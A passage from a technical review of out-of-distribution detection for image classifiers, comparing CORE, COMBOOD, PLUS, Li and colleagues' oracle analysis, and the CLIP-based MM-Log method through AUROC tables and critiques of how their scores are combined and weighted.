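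|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| WideResNet-40-2 (CIFAR-100) | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet) | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 3.6 | | |

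The combined score outperforms both single scores on all five networks. Membership is the stronger signal on ImageNet but the weaker one on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the CIFAR-100 features have only 512 or 640 entries, which makes estimates of the residual noisier.

Combining the signals can lower AUROC on some datasets even when it raises the average over all eight. On ResNet-50, adding membership to the energy score raises AUROC from 84.9% to 95.4% on Textures and from 79.5% to 82.5% on NINCO, but lowers it from 70.3% to 67.6% on SSB-hard.

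With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, CORE trails the energy score alone by 1.8 points on both networks, and NNGuide by 2.1 on ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider it inherent to any score that tests membership in a class. When OOD images come from classes very similar to the known ones, their x⊥ points in much the same direction as that of images from the known classes. Shin and Kim's PLUS is exposed to the same problem because it also looks for deviations tied to the predicted class.

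### Are CORE's two signals independent?

Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's success to x∥ and x⊥ being orthogonal. They describe x⊥ as what the classifier discards, and argue that the two scores therefore fail almost independently.

The algebra doesn't support the description. The logit of any class i is

wᵢᵀx = wᵢᵀx∥ + wᵢᵀx⊥

and the last term is zero only if wᵢ is at right angles to x⊥. That always holds for the predicted class but generally not for the others. In the toy classifier, suppose the network assigns the in-between image (3, 3, 0.5) to the first class. Its x⊥ is then (0, 3, 0.5), and the second class's logit of 3 comes entirely from this supposedly discarded part. If x⊥ were zero, the energy score would be 3.05 instead of 3.69.

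The membership score of the same image is only 0.16, because x⊥ points mostly towards the second class. This low score reflects competition between classes, which can also be seen in the logits. On ViT-B/16, whose last layer generally has no null space, x⊥ can't contain any information that the full set of logits lacks. The membership score still beats the energy score by 3.0 points on this network, so at least there the benefit comes from summarising the information better.

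Yang and colleagues acknowledge that x⊥ affects the other logits but argue that neural collapse limits the effect. But in a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two classes' weight vectors would be −1/999, so the other classes' weight vectors would be almost perpendicular to the predicted class's and would lie almost entirely in the space that contains x⊥. Collapse could still limit the effect by making x⊥ short, but it does this for training images and doesn't necessarily do it for OOD images.

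Even if the two scores used parts of the feature that are at right angles, the scores could still be statistically dependent. For example, if a feature has two entries that are always equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), the parts along the two axes are at right angles, but either one determines the other. Whether two signals vary together depends on the images, so it has to be measured.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores are nearly independent, citing correlations of 0.30 on ResNet-18 with SVHN as the OOD set and 0.40 on ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. Independent scores would have a correlation of zero. These values accompany plots that show ID and OOD images together, and pooling the two groups raises the correlation whenever both scores tend to be lower on OOD images. The table's separate correlations for ID and OOD images are more informative. They range from 0.05 to 0.49 and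 are close to zero for three of the five networks, but not for the WideResNet.

The correlations also don't explain the gains. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's weaker ranking on the WideResNet to its higher correlation, but the combination gains the most on that network, at 3.6 points. ResNet-18 has one of the lowest correlations and the smallest gain. Five networks are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these results give the proposed explanation little support.

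When the two scores are added, a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. If an OOD image's energy score lies three standard deviations above the ID mean and its membership score three below, they add up to zero, which is average for ID images. The sum therefore doesn't work like a logical "or", as is sometimes claimed, because an anomaly in one score isn't always enough to flag an image. Taking the lower of the two scores would come closer to an "or". Yang and colleagues tested a smooth version of this rule, and it averaged 83.8%, below the plain sum's 84.9%, so combining moderate evidence from both scores apparently helps more than reacting to a strong anomaly in one.

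### Combining two distances without logits

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024), in *COMBOOD*, also add two scores, but neither uses the logits. One is the nearest-neighbour distance d_NN. The other is a marginal Mahalanobis distance d_M, measured to the mean of all training images. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every image, the score is

−√n · log(d_NN) − d_M² / 2

where n is the number of feature entries and a low value suggests OOD. Rajasekaran and colleagues say they avoid weights because users would have to choose them arbitrarily, but the factor √n acts as one. For a feature with 512 entries it is about 22.6.

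The two distances use different measurements of the image. For the Mahalanobis distance, COMBOOD records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, then transforms them to make their distributions more symmetric. Rajasekaran and colleagues use these values because earlier layers contain information that the final feature has lost, and because the extreme values restore some of the information about magnitude that scaling to length one removes.

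Both parts of COMBOOD are class-agnostic, so it lacks the class information that ViM, NNGuide and CORE take from the logits. In tests by Yang and colleagues on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, its results resemble those of a class-agnostic score. It reached 96.4% on Textures and 94.5% on ImageNet-O but only 51.8% on SSB-hard, barely above chance. The small reference set contributed to these results, since using all the training images raised the average over the eight test sets from 76.7% to 82.4%.

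On the CIFAR-100 networks, by contrast, COMBOOD had the best average of all the methods, with 87.7% on ResNet-18 against 82.1% for CORE. Yang and colleagues report that its Mahalanobis part is no better than chance on ResNet-18 with SVHN's house numbers, and so adds only noise. But COMBOOD reached 97.9% on that pair, 12.1 points more than the nearest-neighbour distance alone, and noise can't produce such a gain. Perhaps they tested the Mahalanobis part on the final feature instead of on the extreme values.

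COMBOOD's high average may also depend on how the test images were prepared. It reached 99.0% on the LSUN scenes, which had been resized, but only 76.2% on Places365, which also shows scenes. The gap was much smaller for the nearest-neighbour distance, which scored 87.1% on LSUN and 77.4% on Places365. Because the two datasets have similar content, the extreme values in the early layers may reflect traces of the resizing more than the absence of a known class.

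## Can one combination serve both kinds of image?

On a ResNet-50, ViM and CORE both beat the energy score on texture photographs and lose to it on SSB-hard. Shin and Kim's method, PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), instead adds a signal meant only for images that resemble a known class, and relies on an existing score to detect everything else. They added PLUS in the same way to 18 detectors on each of seven ImageNet networks.

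### Sixteen directions for each class

PLUS starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, or neurons. The input here is an image's feature x, scaled to length one. The encoder computes activations for 6,144 neurons and sets all but the 32 largest to zero. The decoder then approximates the feature as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

where b is a constant vector, hⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ is that neuron's direction in feature space. Training uses only ID features and no labels. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for human-readable concepts inside language models, but Shin and Kim make no such claim for theirs and treat it purely as a source of directions.

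Two images of the same class rarely activate the same neurons. On ViT-B/16, they share only about 5 of their 32. A class mean or covariance makes no sense if the coordinates change from image to image, so PLUS fixes them in advance. For each class c, it picks the 16 neurons with the highest average activation on that class's training images and converts their directions into 16 perpendicular ones, the columns of a matrix Q_c. A test image with predicted class c then gets the score

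z(x) = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c), with u = Q_cᵀ(x − b)

Here μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of u over the training images of class c, and a high z suggests OOD. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, but it covers only 16 directions and uses a separate covariance for each class instead of a shared one. In the full feature space of a ResNet-50, each class would need a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix, and about 1,200 images per class are too few to estimate an invertible one. With 16 directions, Shin and Kim need at most 300 images per class.

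Using few directions also reduces the dilution described earlier. In that example, going from 101 directions to 16 would raise the AUROC from about 67% to about 82%, provided the unusual direction is one of the 16.

The last step adds z to the existing score A, with A's sign set so that high values suggest OOD:

S(x) = (A(x) − mean of A) / (SD of A) + 0.5 · (z(x) − mean of z) / (SD of z)

The means and standard deviations (SD) come from ID validation images that the network classifies correctly. Shin and Kim chose the weight of 0.5 in advance, to give the existing score twice as much influence as z, and never changed it.

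### Large gains on weak detectors, small ones on strong detectors

Near-OOD AUROC, averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, rose in all 126 combinations of detector and network. The next table gives AUROC in percent for a few of them.

| Network and score | SSB-hard: alone | SSB-hard: with PLUS | NINCO: alone | NINCO: with PLUS | Textures: alone | Textures: with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy score | 72.08 | 77.98 | 79.70 | 83.43 | 88.70 | 91.77 |
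| ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance | 59.47 | 68.86 | 77.66 | 81.75 | 97.53 | 97.51 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | 66.42 | 72.41 | 82.99 | 84.05 | 98.34 | 97.88 |
| ResNet-50, ASH | 72.89 | 77.77 | 83.45 | 84.91 | 96.90 | 96.30 |
| ViT-B/16, energy score | 58.80 | 69.80 | 66.02 | 76.75 | 81.17 | 84.07 |
| ViT-B/16, nearest-neighbour distance | 65.80 | 71.62 | 82.06 | 85.55 | 91.14 | 89.71 |
| ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ | 72.56 | 74.59 | 87.19 | 87.58 | 90.94 | 89.20 |
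| ViT-B/16, ASH | 53.90 | 68.66 | 52.51 | 72.35 | 48.53 | 62.66 |

On ResNet-50, ASH with PLUS comes close to serving both kinds of image, scoring 77.77% on SSB-hard and 96.30% on Textures. On ViT-B/16, the same combination scores only 68.66% and 62.66%, because ASH does badly on that network and PLUS only partly compensates. Adding z in a fixed way therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a suitable detector for each network.

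Strong detectors make only modest gains on NINCO, the cleaner of the two near-OOD sets. With ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ gains 1.1 points on NINCO and 6.0 on SSB-hard. With ViT-B/16, it gains 0.4 and 2.0. Part of the larger gain on SSB-hard may come from flagging that set's contaminated images, so the NINCO results are more reliable.

PLUS also looks slightly better when measured by AUROC than by FPR95. In four of the 126 combinations (MSP and fDBD, each on ResNet-18 and Wide-ResNet50-2), adding PLUS raised the detector's AUROC but made it accept more near-OOD images at the FPR95 threshold.

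Even the combination with the highest near-OOD AUROC (84.95%), GEN with PLUS on ConvNeXt-B, accepts 52.6% of near-OOD images. On ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, every combination accepts at least 60.8%.

Any second detector might have helped, so Shin and Kim replaced z with one of six existing scores at the same weight. On average, this raised near-OOD AUROC by 3.9 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 6.5 for z, and by 1.9 points on ResNet-50, compared with 4.8 for z. An ordinary ensemble of two detectors would therefore provide a sizeable part of the improvement on ViT-B/16. But z also contains information that the other scores miss, since adding it as a third score improved each of 714 two-detector ensembles, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average depending on the network.

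### Why textures gain less

On both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, PLUS raised the Textures AUROC of nine detectors and lowered that of the other nine. On ViT-B/16, the nine that improved all had an AUROC below 87% without PLUS, and the nine that got worse were all above 88%. The losses were small, at most about 1.8 points. On ResNet-50, 13 of the 18 detectors improved.

The signal z is itself weak on textures. On the two transformers, its AUROC was about 74% to 78% on Textures and about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim say this is because close-ups without objects or scenes deviate little within the predicted class's 16 directions. The score also does not use the rest of the feature, which includes most of the directions that the residual score uses.

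Their explanation is hard to reconcile with their account of far-OOD images, which mostly fail to activate the directions of their predicted class. If a texture failed to activate those directions, it would lie far from the class mean along them, and its z should be high. Perhaps textures are an exception because the network assigns them to whichever class they activate most. Measuring the 16 coordinates on textures could show whether this is so.

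A simple model shows when adding z hurts. Suppose both standardised scores have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, for ID and OOD images alike, and a correlation of ρ within each group. If OOD images raise the existing score by *a* on average and z by *c*, then with a weight of β the combined score has

AUROC = Φ( (a + βc) / √(2(1 + β² + 2βρ)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an existing score that is good on textures (a = 1.9, an AUROC of 91.0%) and a z that is weaker (c = 1, or 76.0%). With a weight of 0.5 and independent scores, the combination reaches 93.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 90.0%, below the existing score alone. A weak signal can therefore improve a strong one, but only if it adds enough new evidence to outweigh the noise it brings. Shin and Kim report rank correlations of up to 0.83 between z and the existing scores,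 high enough for this effect to be a plausible cause of the losses on Textures.

### The weight is a choice between kinds of image

The same model explains why no single weight can be best for every OOD set. The table adds a set of look-alikes on which both scores are equally good (a = c = 1). The correlation is still 0.5, and AUROC is in percent.

| Weight of z | Look-alikes | Textures |
|---|---|---|
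| 0 | 76.0 | 91.0 |
| 0.25 | 78.0 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 78.9 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 88.2 |

The best weight is (c − ρa) / (a − ρc), which is 1 for these look-alikes and about 0.04 for these textures. A weight of 0.25 gives most of the gain on look-alikes with almost no loss on textures.

Shin and Kim found a similar pattern when they varied the weight of z, using Mahalanobis++ as the existing score. Near-OOD AUROC levelled off at a weight of about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept rising on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. Far-OOD AUROC typically peaked near 0.25 and then declined. They kept 0.5 because choosing 0.25 after seeing these results would have meant tuning the method on OOD data.

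The autoencoder size that worked best for z also differed between near-OOD and far-OOD images on six of the seven networks. On ResNet-18, it was 24,576 neurons for near-OOD images and 2,048 for far-OOD images. But once z was part of a combination, choosing the best size for each network instead of using 6,144 neurons for all of them would have raised near-OOD AUROC by only 0.23 points on average.

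### Which parts of PLUS matter

Shin and Kim also replaced the directions and the covariance separately, again with Mahalanobis++ as the existing score. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent.

| Directions used for z | Covariance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis++ alone) | – | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| Each class's 16 most active neurons | Class's own | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
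| Each class's 16 most active neurons | Shared by all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| Each class's 16 most active neurons | None (plain distance) | 80.33 | 75.46 | 80.04 |
| 16 random directions | Class's own | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| Each class's 16 principal components | Class's own | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |
| The same 16 principal components for all classes | Class's own | 80.05 | 77.01 | 79.41 |

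Adding a distance with fewer dimensions helps only if its directions capture something about the training images. Random directions give no gain on any of the three networks, and sixteen neurons chosen at random from the autoencoder hardly help.

The choice of covariance matters most on ResNet-50, where sharing one across classes reduces the gain from 3.5 points to 0.1. Sharing can hide a deviation that is large for one class. If one class has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some direction and another has 2, their average variance is 2.125. With separate covariances, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to the squared distance for the first class and 1 for the second. With the shared covariance, it adds 1.9 for both, so a deviation that is extreme for the first class looks ordinary.

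These results support class-specific covariances more clearly than they support a sparse autoencoder. Separate principal components for each class do better than the active neurons on five of the seven networks, and the averages over all seven are almost equal (79.70% and 79.73%). On ResNet-50, even a single set of directions for all classes provides 2.3 of the 3.5 points, as long as each class has its own covariance. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because its results are more consistent. It is at most 0.93 points behind the best choice of directions, compared with up to 1.91 points for separate principal components.

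### The case against any fixed score

PLUS assumes that ID data can show which directions will matter for OOD images. Li and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general, and tried to measure how much performance detectors lose as a result. They used two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K. Their OOD sets included Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes.

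Li and colleagues' benchmark is an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate ID features from the features of one particular OOD set and tested on held-out images. No real detector has examples from that OOD set in advance. They treat any error the oracle makes as irreducible, because the network gives some ID and OOD images features that can't be told apart. The oracle fell clearly short of perfect detection on the harder sets. On ImageNet-OOD, it scored more than 5 points below perfect AUROC even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

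Irrelevant directions are a second source of error. To measure it, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recalculated the Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. If a detector's AUROC rose from 75% to 87% with the chosen directions, and the oracle reached 90%, then 10 of the original 25 missing points would come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant directions and 3 from other causes. On the ViTs, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

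The chosen directions didn't transfer between OOD sets. On ViT-S/16, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This agrees with earlier evidence that house numbers and look-alikes deviate from CIFAR images in different directions.

"Irreducible" is too strong for the first kind of error, because the oracle is linear. Suppose ID images have values near 0 in some direction and OOD images have values near −3 or 3, equally often. A linear classifier that uses this direction does no better than chance, while the distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance can detect such OOD images, so the oracle isn't a strict upper limit for it. The gain of 10 points comes from using the OOD data to choose the best of four settings, so it measures the benefit of knowing the best setting in advance, not what a better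 method could achieve.

### Do hybrids escape the objection?

Li and colleagues also tested combinations of features and logits directly. Their own combination, Hybrid-Add, is the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis distance and MSP. On Textures, it beat both of its parts on some networks, which they accept as evidence that the two signals can fail on different images. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over the better part. ViM didn't consistently beat MSP and the Mahalanobis distance either, and on the ViTs it was barely better or even worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD. (They show these comparisons only as charts, without exact values.)

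They argue that a hybrid has the same problems as its parts, including failure on OOD images whose features match those of ID images. Logit scores also make many errors on their own. Over 14 networks and the three OOD sets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the FPR95 threshold. Some errors come from ID images, because an ImageNet photograph of two known objects can make the network as uncertain as an unknown object does. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID images, the AUROC of logit scores on ImageNet-OOD was about 60%.

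One of their examples is less convincing. All the logit scores they tried were close to chance on the "striped" category of Textures, and they present this result as overconfidence on OOD images. But many of those photographs show zebras, for which confidence is appropriate.

The objection to hybrids is strongest for images with identical features. It explains less well why Hybrid-Add so often fails to improve on its component scores. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance does poorly on some networks, and that alone may be why adding it to MSP helps little. CORE, which uses a different feature signal, did better on average than either of its component scores.

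PLUS is a better test of the claim about irrelevant directions. It chooses its directions from ID data alone and improves near-OOD AUROC for every detector, so ID data contain some useful information about where look-alikes deviate. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' stronger claim that the relevant directions can't be fully identified without OOD data. The directions that help on SSB-hard contribute little on Textures, much as we would expect from the transfer experiment. PLUS limits the effect of this weakness by adding its signal to an existing score instead of replacing it.

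The obstacle isn't that a single number can't flag two kinds of image. Suppose half of all OOD images are textures with density p_T(x) in feature space and half are look-alikes with density p_L(x). The ranking with the highest possible AUROC then comes from

½ · p_T(x) / p_ID(x) + ½ · p_L(x) / p_ID(x)

This single fixed score can be high for either kind of image, but computing it requires the densities of the OOD images and their proportions, which ID data don't provide.

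### A fusion test with images and text

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) offers a different test because it reports the effect of each signal separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to compare images with texts such as "a photo of a dog". Its method, MM-Log, uses both the original CLIP and a copy adapted to ImageNet-1K with a few images per class.

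This gives two image features and two text features for each class, and therefore four cosine similarities. The method adds them up to get one logit per class and computes the energy score from these logits. All four similarities compare an image with the known classes, so the combination has no class-agnostic part and can't show whether features and logits complement each other. Its results can still show whether one combined score improves detection of both kinds of image at once.

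The table gives AUROC in percent for different selections of the four similarities, averaged over three training runs.

| Similarities included | Textures | iNaturalist | NINCO | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and original text | 85.83 | 94.16 | 73.96 | 80.36 |
| Adapted image and adapted text | 88.76 | 91.35 | 71.69 | 79.82 |
| Both of the above | 86.23 | 93.40 | 72.06 | 79.29 |
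| Adapted pair, plus original image with adapted text | 92.72 | 95.75 | 81.53 | 86.87 |
| Adapted pair, plus adapted image with original text | 87.79 | 94.82 | 74.92 | 79.08 |
| All except the original pair | 93.66 | 96.39 | 82.99 | 88.02 |
| All four | 94.68 | 97.49 | 83.39 | 87.77 |

The full combination improves on the original CLIP by 8.9 points on Textures and 9.4 on NINCO, so one combination can help with both kinds of image. It still does 11 points worse on NINCO than on Textures, and it accepts 59.4% of NINCO images as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold.

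Combining more signals doesn't always help. On NINCO, adding the original and adapted pairs together gives worse results than using the original pair alone. Nearly all the improvement comes from comparing the original image feature with the adapted text, and comparing the adapted image feature with the original text adds much less. This suggests that the original image feature preserves information that adaptation damages, although Tamang and colleagues attribute the success more generally to agreement between the original and adapted versions. Adding the original pair to the other three changes the results by about 1 point or less, which is often no more than the difference between training runs.

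Tamang and colleagues also prove that if adaptation turns an image's feature, or the text feature of a class, by an angle δ, the sum of the four similarities for that class can't exceed 4 cos(δ/2). This is meant to limit the total for an OOD image that gets high similarities only from the adapted version. But the bound is loose. At 60 degrees the limit is 3.46, whereas an ordinary ID image with four similarities of 0.3 would total 1.2, so the limit would have no effect on detection. Tamang and colleagues also say that the bound doesn't show that OOD images have larger angles than ID images. The support for the method therefore comes from measurements, as it does for NNGuide.

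### What ID data can settle

Someone who deploys a classifier usually has plenty of ID images and no representative OOD images. The ID images are enough to compute class means, covariances and the directions PLUS uses. They also show how each score varies, which threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and how strongly two scores correlate, which is ρ in the formula for the AUROC of a weighted sum. But the best weight depends on *a* and *c*, the amounts by which OOD images raise each score, and ID images don't provide these.

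Some settings follow from the ID features alone. Shin and Kim found that using only 2 directions per class instead of 16 did the most harm on networks with a low participation ratio,

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the training features along principal component i. Like the effective rank, this ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none. A low value is a warning against using very few directions. It was a clear trend, but it rests on only seven networks.

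Fitting the ID data more closely does not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues started with the covariance used for the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The resulting model of the ID features became less accurate, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

They also give a one-dimensional example in which ID values have a mean of 0, OOD values have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that fits the ID data perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. If its assumed mean is moved far below 0, the detector fits the ID data badly but flags high values, and its AUROC rises to 92.1%. Choosing this mean requires knowing that OOD values are higher, which can't be learned from the ID data.

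The weight in a combination therefore depends on which OOD images one expects. Someone who mainly expects unlisted species or products could give a signal like z more weight, and someone who expects close-ups, damaged images or pictures from another domain could give it less. Shin and Kim's results suggest 0.25 as a cautious starting weight when both kinds are possible, but that value is based on their OOD test sets, not on ID data.

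A system could avoid choosing a weight by using two separate thresholds, rejecting an image if either the residual or z exceeds the value that 97.5% of ID images stay below. This rejects at most 5% of ID images, whatever the correlation between the two scores, and a very ordinary z can't cancel out an extreme residual. However, each threshold is less strict towards OOD images than it would be if its score were used alone and could reject the whole 5%. Splitting the 5% equally is still a guess about which kinds of OOD image will arrive. If nearly all of them are look-alikes, most of the residual's share is wasted.
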